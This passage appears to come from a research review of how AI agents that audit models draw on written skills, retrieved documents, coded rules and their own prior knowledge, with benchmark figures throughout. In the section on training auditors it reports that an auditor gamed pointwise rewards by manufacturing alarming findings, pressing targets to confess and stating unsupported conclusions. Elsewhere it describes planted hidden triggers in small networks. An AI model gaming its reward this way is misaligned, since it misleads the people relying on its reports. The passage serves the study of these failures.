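Experts can also write down how to do a job. Coding agents now commonly use "skills", which are folders of instructions that may include scripts and reference files. The agent first sees only each skill's name and a short description, and opens the rest if the skill looks useful.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much these folders help on 87 professional tasks, from hydrology to financial filings. None of the tasks is an audit, but many depend on specialist knowledge that an auditor might also lack. Each skill had to apply to a whole class of problems, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, expert-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 percentage points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7), probably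 because models already know the usual mathematical methods.

For three of these combinations, Li, Liu and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills. A fresh copy of the agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
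| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills may have lowered scores for reasons other than bad instructions. In most of the examined Codex and Gemini runs, the second agent never opened the skills. In some Claude runs, writing the skill used up the effort that should have gone into the task. *SkillGenBench* (2026) adds that these skills were written for a single task and used immediately, which is not how people would build a library. Older citations give a much smaller loss; *SoK* (2026), for example, quotes 1.3 points from the benchmark's first version.

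Some self-written skills were wrong, though. In one task, the agent had to find the mass of an object from a 3D scan. In its own skill, the agent had listed as a "critical gotcha" that the scan was in millimetres, and had included a script that converted the units. In both runs, it used the script without question and got the mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert's skill included a warning against exactly this assumption.

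Agents can do better if they see how their instructions perform. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent try out a skill, study the failed attempts, revise the skill and repeat. With GPT-6 Luna on 83 of the SkillsBench tasks, the revised skills reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for expert-written skills. The agent had also used this procedure to improve its own instructions for revising skills. Without that step, the revised skills reached 55.9%.

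This helps with tasks that can be scored automatically, but an audit of a hospital's risk model can't be, because nobody knows in advance which findings are correct. People could plant flaws in models to score practice audits, and an agent might learn from those scores to search more thoroughly or use its tools better. It would learn medical rules this way only if the people who planted the flaws already knew them.

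### What can go wrong when every document is correct?

Even if every stored document is accurate, the agent may not find the passage it needs. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) mixed the expert-written skills from SkillsBench into a collection of about 34,000 others and measured how many of the right ones appeared among the first five results. A single search by meaning found 47.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 found 26.6% with keyword search alone and 65.5%, its best result, when it could write several queries, inspect the results and search the full text. An auditor would have similar trouble if, say, a target's input is called "irregular pulse" and the guideline mentions only atrial fibrillation.

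Agents also leave useful documents unopened. The table shows how Opus 4.6's success rate fell as Liu, Ji and colleagues made the conditions more realistic.

| Documents available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The right skills, with an order to read them all | 55.4% |
| The right skills, to open or not | 51.2% |
| The right skills among irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A large collection that includes the right skills | 40.1% |
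| A large collection without them | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

The agent opened all the relevant skills in 49% of runs when it was given only those, and in 31% when irrelevant ones were mixed in. Two weaker models did slightly worse with a collection of loosely related skills than with no skills, probably because they followed advice that did not apply.

Li, Liu and colleagues concluded, by contrast, that finding the skills is usually not the bottleneck. They counted an agent as having found the skills if it opened any of the task's skills, which is easier than opening all of them. In both studies, opening a document was not enough for the agent to succeed. Kimi K2.5 opened skills more readily than Claude did, but ordering it to read them all made no difference to its success rate.

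These losses compound in an audit. Suppose the agent's search finds the relevant guideline two times out of three, and the agent opens it half of those times. The guideline then plays a part in only one audit in three, and readers of the final reports may not be able to tell which one. It is safer to name essential documents in the agent's instructions and require the agent to read them. Liu, Ji and colleagues also had some success letting the agent adapt the retrieved material to the task before starting. On a general benchmark of command-line tasks, retrieval and adaptation together raised Opus 4.6's score from 57.7% to 65.5%.

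Giving the agent a complete guideline may not help much either. In SkillsBench, skills of compact or standard length raised success by about 20 points, but comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7. The best ones contained details that an agent could not guess, such as the quirks of a data source or a condition that must always hold. For an auditing agent, a page of cut-offs and known exceptions is probably more useful than the full guideline it came from.

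The hardest problem is that a statement can be correct but leave unclear where it applies. Expert-written skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute this to skills that prescribed one sound but heavy procedure, with no guidance on when to use something simpler. Labels can be ambiguous in a similar way. Swiss-Prot labels whole regions of a protein, but one feature that Simon and Zou studied was active at only two of the hundreds of positions in each region of a certain type. It was active at 1.1% of the labelled positions, but in every labelled region.

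A medical sentence such as "atrial fibrillation worsens the outlook after a stroke" could be about the average patient or about every patient, so two agents could read the same accurate guideline and reach opposite verdicts on one model. The agent should quote the passage next to its finding and state which reading it tested, so that a stroke physician can tell whether an apparent disagreement between the model and the guideline comes from the model or from the agent's interpretation.

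## How far can the agent rely on what it already knows?

A general-purpose language model is trained on much medical, legal and engineering text, so an auditing agent's learned prior may already include much of what a written constraint or guideline would provide. Researchers first tried relying on this knowledge with models simple enough to print as graphs.

### GPT-4 and the pneumonia graphs

In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues trained an additive model on the pneumonia records in which asthma had appeared to lower the risk of death. They gave GPT-4 the model's graphs one at a time, each as a list of ranges and values. The list for age began at −0.467 log-odds below 50 and ended at 0.503 above 88. The whole model was 43,592 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), more than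 GPT-4 could read at once.

In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 to watch for abnormal or surprising patterns and rank them. One pattern was a fall in risk at very high levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. GPT-4 suggested that the model's training data included too few such patients, or that these patients had received more aggressive care. More aggressive care is also the usual explanation of the asthma effect. A clinician rated GPT-4's answer as accurate and potentially useful.

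Other answers were worse. The second surprise GPT-4 listed was that risk fell as blood pressure rose, and its stated reason was that high blood pressure usually means poor health. That is true of people in general, but low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in patients admitted with pneumonia, so a physician would expect risk to fall as pressure rises from a low level. GPT-4 probably raised a false alarm by applying a fact about the general population to pneumonia patients.

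GPT-4 also put the average 82-year-old's risk of death at 57.2%. It read the correct value, 0.29, from the age graph but converted it to a probability as if nothing else contributed to the risk. About 11% of the patients died, which corresponds to log-odds of about −2.1, and adding 0.29 gives a risk of roughly 14%. Lengerich and colleagues accepted GPT-4's answer because it had read the graph and done the conversion correctly. A physician would have known that pneumonia does not kill more than half of the 82-year-olds in hospital with it. That knowledge was presumably in GPT-4's training data too, but GPT-4 did not use it to check its answer.

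Bordt and colleagues tested how accurately the models read graphs, using 31 of them. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 graphs. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, read only 3 of the 75 values correctly. When Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about a pneumonia model but left out the graphs, it still listed five surprising effects, each with a plausible explanation. GPT-4 replied that it could not see a model.

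Bordt and colleagues altered some of the graphs to test whether GPT-4 was describing them or recalling its training data. In a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic, they swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 reported that being male improved the chance of survival and called this counterintuitive. They also inverted a model of iris flowers, and GPT-4's description matched the inverted version, although its training data included the original data. They called this evidence far from conclusive because they had tried only a few examples.

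Neither paper counted misses or false alarms, because nobody had a full list of the faults in the pneumonia model. The papers also didn't test whether the surprising patterns held in new patients. In earlier work, experts had designed a separate statistical test for each kind of surprising pattern, which gave them some control over false discoveries that GPT-4's lists lacked. The method also works only on models made of graphs, which rules out neural networks.

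### Thirty-two stroke models

The stroke study by Liu and Yang filled most of these gaps. They trained their models on patients who joined the trial up to March 1995 and kept the 7,686 who joined later for testing. They used four kinds of model (logistic regression, an additive model, boosted trees and a neural network) and two outcomes (death, and death or dependency, at six months). This gave eight clean models. They then made three flawed copies of each, with one flaw per copy:

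- An under-predicted subgroup. The copy lowers the log-odds by 1.0 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women with hemianopia (loss of half the field of vision). This would turn a 20% risk into about 8%.
- A reversed risk factor. A factor that should raise the risk lowers it by the same amount.
- An implausible step. The log-odds jump up or down by 1.0 at an arbitrary point, such as age 69.

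The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could query a model but not look inside it. Its prompt was the same for clean and flawed copies and did not mention planted flaws. The prompt described the three kinds of problem, but the auditor had to supply the established risk factors itself. The prompt also asked for each report in a form that a program could check, and Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the reports before the first run.

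The auditor also had to write a formula that reproduced the model's predictions. On average, these formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for a simpler formula that an analyst fitted. The auditor's formulas were long, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42, but they show that it could measure what the models computed.

The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models (96%) and listed it first in 68 of those 69. For each model, it either found the flaw in all three runs or missed it in all three, so the result rests on 24 models, and the true rate could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. Rerunning the same auditor therefore did not help it catch the one flaw it had missed.

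That flaw was in a logistic regression for death, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are. The original effect was the smallest of those they reversed, averaging 0.29 log-odds, while the others ranged from 0.44 to 1.75. But its size may not fully explain why the auditor missed the flaw. The auditor's formulas for the logistic regressions were nearly exact, so it had probably measured the negative effect and failed to recognise it as wrong. In another model it recognised a reversed effect of atrial fibrillation, though that reversal changed the affected patients' log-odds by about as much (0.63 on average, against 0.58 for visuospatial disorder). The auditor may have caught that flaw because atrial fibrillation is a better-known risk factor, but a single miss is too little to establish the cause.

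Most of the successes needed little medical knowledge. An abrupt jump at age 69 looks odd whatever the subject, and so can a subgroup that differs from the rest of the model. Only the reversals required the auditor to know which way an effect should go, and it found seven of the eight. The seven involved age, drowsiness (twice), unconsciousness, weakness in a leg or foot (twice) and atrial fibrillation. Even here the knowledge needed was basic, since a non-specialist would know that unconscious patients die more often. The audit is therefore little guide to how well the auditor would do when it needs specialised knowledge, such as of an unusual exception or a U-shaped effect.

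### Why did a simple script do better?

The script that Liu and Yang wrote for comparison found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed their check. But the comparison favoured the script. Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it, and they gave it the list of ten established factors, which included every factor they had reversed. The script also measured effects in the same way as the program that judged the reports, with thresholds at least as strict, so its reports were almost certain to pass. Even so, an early version found no planted subgroups in a trial on simulated outcomes, and Liu and Yang had to improve its search before the audits began.

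The auditor also had some help. Its prompt listed the three kinds of problem to look for, so the study does not show what the auditor would find without that hint. The planted flaws were large, and the auditor may already have known some of the results, because the trial's data are public and many researchers have analysed them.

A short script seems to be enough when people can say in advance what would be wrong, as they did for visuospatial disorder by putting it on the list.

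### What else did the auditor report?

A hospital would receive the auditor's whole list, including items that matched no planted flaw. Across the 96 runs, the auditor reported 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them against the models. A reported step or subgroup effect passed if it was at least 0.25 log-odds in the reported direction. A claim that an effect ran the wrong way passed if the factor's average effect was negative. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of the checkable reports to fail, but 655 (60%) did. They then sorted the failures into groups that they defined after seeing the results.

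| Kind of problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Present but too small | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described something real. The auditor measured the 409 small steps well but judged poorly which ones mattered. All of them came from boosted trees and additive models, whose predictions move in steps by design. Their median size was 0.15 log-odds, enough to turn a 20% risk into about 22.5%, and one in eight was smaller than 0.05. The auditor's instructions were to report only problems that a careful clinical reviewer would want corrected, and few reviewers would ask for steps this small to be corrected.

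The reports of wrong directions are more worrying because they depend most directly on medical knowledge. Liu and Yang could not find what was described in more than half of the checkable ones (62 of 113) in the model. Only 22 passed, and at least 21 of those named a planted reversal, so the auditor's claims that other effects contradicted medical knowledge almost never passed. The other 29 were true of a minority of patients, and a physician might want to look at some of those.

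The auditor reported more problems on clean models than on flawed ones, with averages of 17.3 and 10.0 per run, and it reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. In those 24 runs, the first item on the list passed the check only 6 times and was not in the model at all 11 times, though someone who had seen only the flawed models might decide to trust it. A hospital would not know in advance which kind of model it had. Liu and Yang therefore suggest that a program should test every reported problem on the model before a person reads the list. The test takes only more queries and no patient records, but it cannot determine whether a real step of 0.3 is a fault.

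### Did the unexpected patterns hold in later patients?

The prompt also included a request for every relationship in the model that was not standard medical knowledge. Such a relationship could be a discovery or noise the model had learned. Liu and Yang tested each one on the patients who joined the trial later, adjusting for all 25 inputs. A relationship held if it had the predicted direction and the uncertainty was small enough to rule out zero.

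They ran the same test on two other lists. One came from a regression scan, a conventional program that picks out the strongest relationships in the training records. The other consisted of random pairs of inputs with random directions. The last two columns of the table show the results when they first removed every relationship that failed the same test on the training records.

| Source | Proposed | Held in later patients | Passed the test on training records | Of these, held in later patients |
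|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 601 | 68 (11%) | 103 | 34 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28 (28%) | 82 | 25 (30%) |
| Random pairs | 348 | 20 (6%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |

The scan's 28% is higher than the auditor's 11%, but the scan produced a shorter list of only its strongest candidates. After the test on the training records, the two did about equally well. They also found mostly the same relationships. Counting each relationship once per outcome, 19 of the auditor's passed both tests, and the scan also found 16 of those.

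The auditor assigned each relationship a probability of being true. Given a pair in which only one relationship held, it rated that one more likely 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its medical knowledge helped it recognise that a relationship was unexpected but helped it little in judging whether the relationship was true. This is not surprising, because the auditor could not have read about a relationship that is missing from the medical literature.

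### Does the agent read the evidence or remember the answer?

An agent can also reach a correct conclusion from memory, without learning anything from the target. This is a problem because an audit looks for ways the target differs from the literature.

Haklay and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their white-box agent with six published analyses of language-model circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could list one of these circuits from memory. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-5, which judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones, also remembered much of this circuit. Claude did not recognise the research on another circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, but its guess was close to the published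 account. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments, matched the experts about as well as the agent did. Agreement with experts was therefore weak evidence that the agent had discovered anything.

To separate memory from evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results that the agent received. For each experiment they returned

(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result,

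where α ran from 0 (no noise) to 1 (nothing but noise). An agent that merely recited the published answer would do equally well at every level. Instead, accuracy hardly changed up to 0.7 and then dropped sharply, so the agent did need the evidence, even for a circuit it could recite.

The flat stretch up to 0.7 is harder to interpret, because the agent may have used its memory to fill in what the noise hid, or the real pattern may still have been visible. Suppose a component directs 0.8 of its attention to the right name in every sentence. With α at 0.6, the right name keeps at least 0.32, while the scrambled 0.48 can go to a different word in each sentence. An agent that compares ten sentences could still pick out the name.

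The published answers were not always a reliable standard either. Earlier researchers had labelled one component of a small model, Pythia-160M, a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the word or fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. They also examined 40 components that experts had said retrieve the right object in the box task. Across 500 examples, individual components attended most to the right object between 2% and 90% of the time. Grading agents against the experts' labels would therefore give full marks for reciting the label of such a component and count an accurate report of its measured behavior as wrong.

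A more direct test is to change the target so that memory and evidence give different answers. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, did this with small image classifiers. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 all of a network's weights as text, and no tools. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs whose ten classes have a standard order. Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude worked out from the weights that these four outputs belonged together, but it named the classes as if they were still in the standard order. All nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong, and it described the outputs for automobile, ship and truck as four-legged animals.

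Claude also misread a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. It concluded with 70% confidence that the network had been trained on photographs of animals, and it called the output for trees "frog" after finding that a green feature favoured it. Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, and a model with a calculator might have done better. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) is more positive about small networks. In that study, two models translated a game-playing network back into a Python program that played exactly the same games, and the paper concludes that reading a network this way is not just imitation of training data. However, it found the same ability very limited on small language models.

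Memory can also stop an agent from noticing a small departure from a familiar rule. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added new terms to published scientific formulas and had fourteen language models try to work out each altered law by querying a simulator. The models recovered at least the published part 92% of the time when all fourteen could write the original formula from memory, and 61% of the time when none could. But they recovered the complete altered law only 12% to 13% of the time in both cases. In one task, based on the law for how light weakens as it passes through a substance, all fourteen found the published part and none found the complete law.

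A risk model with a planted flaw is a similar problem, since it is a sensible model with something added. Current models vary widely in how often they recover the complete law. GPT-6, the best of the fourteen, did so in 42% of all tasks and in 39% of those whose formula no model remembered, so it relied less on familiarity than the models did on average.

Other evidence is mixed. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests agents in simulations of real laboratories. When the hidden truth was changed but the agents' instructions were not, the agents' conclusions followed the new truth in 8 of the 10 cases that allowed a verdict. By contrast, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that agents routinely ignore evidence they have gathered and fail to revise their beliefs when the data contradict them.

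These results fit together fairly well if agents use memory mainly to fill gaps in the evidence. In the CIFAR-10 case, Claude could find the grouping in the weights. By its own account in another run, though, it could not tell from the weights which member of a pair was which, so it assumed the standard order. An auditor of clinical models could do the same if a hospital had coded 1 as "no atrial fibrillation" and the documentation did not mention it. The auditor would measure the effect correctly but wrongly report that the risk factor was reversed. Repeating part of an audit with neutral names such as "input 7" would show which findings depend on what the auditor believes about the names.

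### Training the auditor

Training can change the agent's prior. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate language models by rewarding it for good audits. Most targets had a hidden behaviour planted in their system prompts, so there was a known answer to find. The difficulty was deciding what counted as a good audit.

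They first tried pointwise rewards, which score each audit on its own. One reward used the open-source tool Petri's score for how concerning the target's behaviour was. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, often by pressing the target to confess. The other was a yes-or-no reward on targets with a planted behaviour, and under it the auditor became aggressive and manipulative. Across the two rewards, the auditor learned either to create alarming results or to state conclusions it had not established, both of which were easier ways to earn the reward than investigating the target.

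They then switched to pairwise rewards, where a judge model read two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and decided which was better. This was harder to game, perhaps because a dramatic but unsupported story looks weaker next to a careful investigation.

Pairwise rewards alone did not prevent false alarms. If every target in training hides something, an auditor can always raise the alarm without being wrong. Rosu and Wang had to mix in targets with no planted behaviour, which made up half of the training in their best version. The table compares the resulting auditor with Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model.

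| Score | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism | 14.0 (4.6 before training) | 13.1 |

The trained auditor's separate score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. Realism improved even though the reward did not target it separately. The auditor also did well on AuditBench's models, whose hidden behaviours come from training rather than a system prompt. It investigated those models with different software.

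Rosu and Wang sorted 81,000 transcripts by strategy to see what the auditor had learned. The best version had settled on controlled experiments, in which it varied the framing of a question or scenario and compared the answers. It no longer pushed the target to confess. This knowledge of how to investigate probably carries over from one subject to another, but it doesn't include whether a given factor raises or lowers risk.

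The same approach might help with the stroke auditor's long lists, because that auditor reported problems on nearly every clean model. Rewarding it for short, accurate lists on clean models could teach it that a step of 0.05 log-odds is not worth reporting. Nobody has yet published such a test on clinical models, and the training would again require experts, this time to decide which models were clean. If one of those models contained a mistake the experts had missed, the auditor would learn to accept it.

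## Which form works best when the same rule is supplied in several ways?

Most studies test one form of knowledge, each on its own targets, so their results are hard to compare. Nusrat and Nusrat come closest to a direct comparison in their radiotherapy study, where they audited the same networks with one protocol supplied as both text and code.

### One protocol, four kinds of audit

The networks screen planning requests for head-and-neck radiotherapy. Each request consists of eight numbers, mostly dose goals in gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation. A network either passes the request to automated planning or escalates it to a physicist. The protocol requires escalation if at least one of these rules applies, and automated planning otherwise:

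- Cap rule: the dose that must cover the tumour region is higher than the highest dose allowed anywhere in it.
- Jaw rule: so much of the jaw lies inside the tumour region that the plan cannot meet the goals for both.
- Cord rule: the dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.
- Missing-structure rule: a goal names a structure that is absent from the patient's file.

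The jaw rule is the only one with two conditions. At most 5% of the tumour region may receive less than the coverage dose, so the volume of jaw that must receive the full dose is

forced volume = jaw inside the region − 0.05 × volume of the region.

The rule applies if more than 0.1 cubic centimetres (cc) of jaw must receive the coverage dose and that dose exceeds the jaw's limit. For example, if a 150 cc region contains 15.3 cc of jaw, 7.8 cc of jaw must receive the coverage dose. If that dose is 66.5 Gy and the jaw's limit is 53.1 Gy, no plan can meet both the coverage goal and the jaw's limit.

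Nusrat and Nusrat planted six kinds of flaw in neural networks through the training data. Four kinds used a confound, in which one rule applied during training only when another did too. For example, if the jaw rule applied only when the cap rule did, a network could ignore the jaw rule and still pass every test drawn from similar data, because the cap rule already gave the right answer. The fifth kind was a cord threshold that was wrong by 3 Gy. The sixth was a hidden trigger that made the network let through requests with a missing structure if the tumour region measured between 212 and 216 cc. Claude Opus 5.5 audited three networks of each kind and three healthy ones, each with 433 weights.

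| Form of the protocol | Confounds and shifted thresholds found | Triggers found | Healthy networks cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no access to the network | Guesses only | Guesses only | Guesses only |
| Text and up to 150 queries | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Text and the network's weights | 15 of 15 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 5, without forcing an answer |
| Code, run on 399,528 requests | 15 of 15 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

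Given only the text, the auditor ranked the jaw rule as the most likely failure in all three attempts. It also got the direction wrong, predicting unnecessary escalations when the planted flaw caused missed ones. These guesses show that the later successes did not come from the protocol alone. Given the weights, the auditor correctly named the ignored rule in all nine networks that ignored one of the other three rules.

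Queries were enough to find the confounds, since a request that breaks only the ignored rule exposes the fault. The trigger was much harder to find. Only about one in 1,300 requests drawn at random from the study's input ranges would reveal it, so 150 random requests have about an 11% chance of including one. The auditor designed its own requests, but it had no reason to try the range of volumes that activates the trigger. In the one trigger network it caught, it described a range 4.5 times too wide.

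Access to the weights lengthened the audits from two or three minutes to as much as tens of minutes and did not improve detection. The auditor also had trouble with the five healthy networks. It cleared two, tentatively cleared a third only when the researchers demanded an answer, raised a false alarm on the fourth, and never reached a verdict on the fifth. A safety filter interrupted many of these audits, which may have made the results worse. All three of Opus 5.5's false claims across the study blamed the jaw rule in networks without a planted jaw-rule flaw. When it ran out of evidence, the auditor seems to have blamed the most conspicuous rule in the text.

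The coded protocol checked all 21 networks in 0.4 seconds. The healthy networks made at most 3 errors, the trigger networks made 354 to 473, and the others made more than 10,000. The protocol did not use the extra requests that Nusrat and Nusrat had sampled around the trigger.

Reading the weights did let the auditor repair all 16 flaws it had found, changing a median of three weights. Retraining on requests labelled by the protocol also worked but changed nearly every weight. However, some of the auditor's repairs used such large weights that they failed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for running networks quickly. In most of these cases, the repaired network sent every request to automated planning. To catch these failures, someone would have to test the repaired network against the coded protocol in the format the hospital uses.

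### Was it the code or the number of tests?

The coded protocol had about 2,700 times as many requests as the auditor with queries, so the study does not separate the effect of the rules' form from the effect of more testing. An agent with the same text and a tool for running programs could probably have coded the four rules itself and run the same test, because the rules are so exact.

The code also had an advantage it would lack in a hospital. The protocol defined which decisions counted as wrong, so a test based on the protocol was bound to match the answer key. The script in Liu and Yang's stroke audit had a similar advantage.

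The study also did not test retrieval. The auditor had the whole protocol in its prompt, which is the best case for a document, since an agent that must search for it may never open it. Each network had only one planted flaw. Four earlier networks turned out to have a second, accidental flaw, which the auditor missed in all four. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, these networks sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time.

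The biggest limitation is the task, since a few lines of code could replace these networks entirely, as Nusrat and Nusrat point out. Hospitals mostly use neural networks for jobs that nobody can write down as four rules, such as outlining organs on a scan. The study therefore supports coding exact rules where they exist, but it can't show how much of an expert's knowledge consists of such rules.

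### Exact rules and rules that need judgement

*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) compared text with code on a wider range of rules. In the text version, a language model read the policy and answered a question about a case. In the logic version, Claude Opus 4.7 translated the policy into a logic program once. A smaller model then extracted the facts of each case without seeing the policy, and a solver applied the rules. The table gives the range of accuracy across four open-weight models.

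| Rules | Policy as text | Policy as logic |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 0–10% | 31% |
| Basketball player transactions | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

Logic helped most where the answer depends on arithmetic and exact conditions. It made little or no difference for workplace conduct, where a typical rule is not to work under the influence of drugs or alcohol. A model still has to judge whether the situation fits such a rule, which leaves little for the solver to compute. On income tax, all four models reached exactly 31% with logic. The translated program they shared probably limited their scores, since Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations.

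The text versions might have done better with stronger models. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turned policies into small questions for a cheap model and combined the answers with ordinary code. On four tasks, these programs scored 78% to 91% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answering the questions. That was about as accurate as GPT-5.5, which scored 82% to 94% when it read the full policy and reasoned at length.

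They differed much more in consistency. When Mazza and Levi ran one task five times, the answer changed at least once in 5% to 7% of cases with the programs, compared with 37% when GPT-5.5 read the policy and 26% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. An auditor with unstable judgements could report different faults each time it examined an unchanged target.

Legal rules show a difference in false alarms. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, had GPT-5 translate laws into code and a small model answer questions about each case. They scored the results by recall, the share of real violations found, and by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of reports that are correct:

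F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On South Korea's privacy law, the small model reading the text directly had a recall of 87.5% but an F1 of only 29.4%, which implies that about 18% of its reports were correct. With the coded law, recall fell to 80.0%, but F1 rose to 55.3% because the model raised many fewer false alarms. Even so, only about 42% of its reports were correct. The gap between text and code was also smaller with a stronger model. On American telemarketing rules, GPT-5 scored 90.7% from the text alone and 92.0% with the coded version.

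### How much does translation into code lose?

Of the published cases, clinical guidelines are the closest to the knowledge a medical auditor needs. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to translate cancer guidelines from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for England and Wales. Three clinicians compared each translated rule with the original. They judged about 55% of the lung cancer translations completely correct and rated the pancreatic cancer translations higher.

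Invented content was rare. The most common error was leaving something out of an otherwise sensible rule, such as the word "urgent" or the name of the disease in a rule requiring surveillance. The model also made errors in the order of procedures, as in a recommendation to offer a scan before draining the bile duct. Some statements produced no rule. For example, a statement that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to a certain scan is about organisations, so no rule about individual patients can represent it.

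Gupta and colleagues then applied the pancreatic rules to 20 written patient cases. Precision was 89%, recall 77% and F1 82.5%. Most errors came from the step that turned each description into facts, not from the rules. The cases used only about 64% of the rules, so the test could not reveal mistakes in the rest.

Complicated laws are also harder to translate. Kim and colleagues' system had an F1 of 90.7% on the EU AI Act, 61.2% on the EU's data protection regulation and 55.3% on the Korean law. The number of cross-references per article rose in the same order, from 0.61 to 0.80 to 1.12.

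Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. In Kim and colleagues' system, a second model reviewed the code and sent it back for correction. None of the code ran without this loop, but they stress that the loop does not establish that the code preserves the law's meaning. Performance also fell when they let the loop run much beyond ten rounds. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives the example of a translation that replaces "greater than" with "less than". A solver accepts both versions because each is consistent on its own. According to *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model may also settle on one reading of an ambiguous requirement without reporting that there was another.

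Examples labelled by experts can expose such mistakes. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to Singapore's building regulations. For each of ten rules, experts drew up an exact flow chart and labelled the parts of a digital building model. Agents then wrote a program, ran it on the labelled building and revised it until it agreed with the experts. On a second building, the programs agreed with the experts on 85.0% of parts, averaged over four language models, and on 97.6% with GPT-5.5. Programs written from the flow chart alone averaged 46.8%. *ARCHER* scored the best version from each run, which probably inflates all of these figures.

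An auditing agent can need expert knowledge to check even a simple building rule. A regulation may require a parking space to be 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long, but a designer can draw the space as a solid block, as painted lines or as an object with stated dimensions. A program that relies on the stated dimensions will fail if they are out of date, and one that measures the outline can miss a column inside the space.

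### The three forms side by side

The table's middle column includes studies that put the text directly in the prompt, so it tends to overstate how well documents work when an agent has to find them itself.

| | Written constraint | Document the agent reads | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Limited to what someone has coded. Some NICE statements gave no rule (Gupta and colleagues). | Potentially the whole document, but Claude Opus 4.6 often left relevant files unopened in the tests by Liu, Ji and colleagues. | Broad, with unknown gaps. The stroke auditor missed one of eight reversed factors (Liu and Yang). |
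| Precision | High for exact rules. The coded protocol separated every flawed network from the healthy ones (Nusrat and Nusrat). | Lower in complex law, at about 18% against 42% for code (Kim and colleagues). | Low for claims that an effect runs the wrong way. Over half described something absent from the model (Liu and Yang). |
| Ease of inspection | Good for short rules. Building checks can run to hundreds of lines (Anand and colleagues). | Anyone can read the text, but not how the agent understood it. | Poor. An agent may not reveal that it is recalling an answer, as Haklay and colleagues found. |
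| Ease of correction | Edit the rule and rerun the test. | Edit the text, though up to 37% of answers changed between identical runs (Mazza and Levi). | Needs retraining, or instructions that override the prior. |
| Cost to write | About $4.59 per building rule in model fees, plus the experts' time (Anand and colleagues). | Little, if the document exists. | Nothing for the user. |
| Unforeseen cases | Can refer them to a person, if the author allows for that (Anand and colleagues). | The agent can use judgement, which worked as well as logic for workplace conduct (Nair and colleagues). | The agent may guess, as it did when it had no access to the radiotherapy networks (Nusrat and Nusrat). |

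Code works best for exact rules that an audit will apply many times. Documents are better for rules that need judgement, and a learned prior is most useful for suggesting what else to test. One audit can use all three forms for these different purposes.

### One rule from guideline to finding

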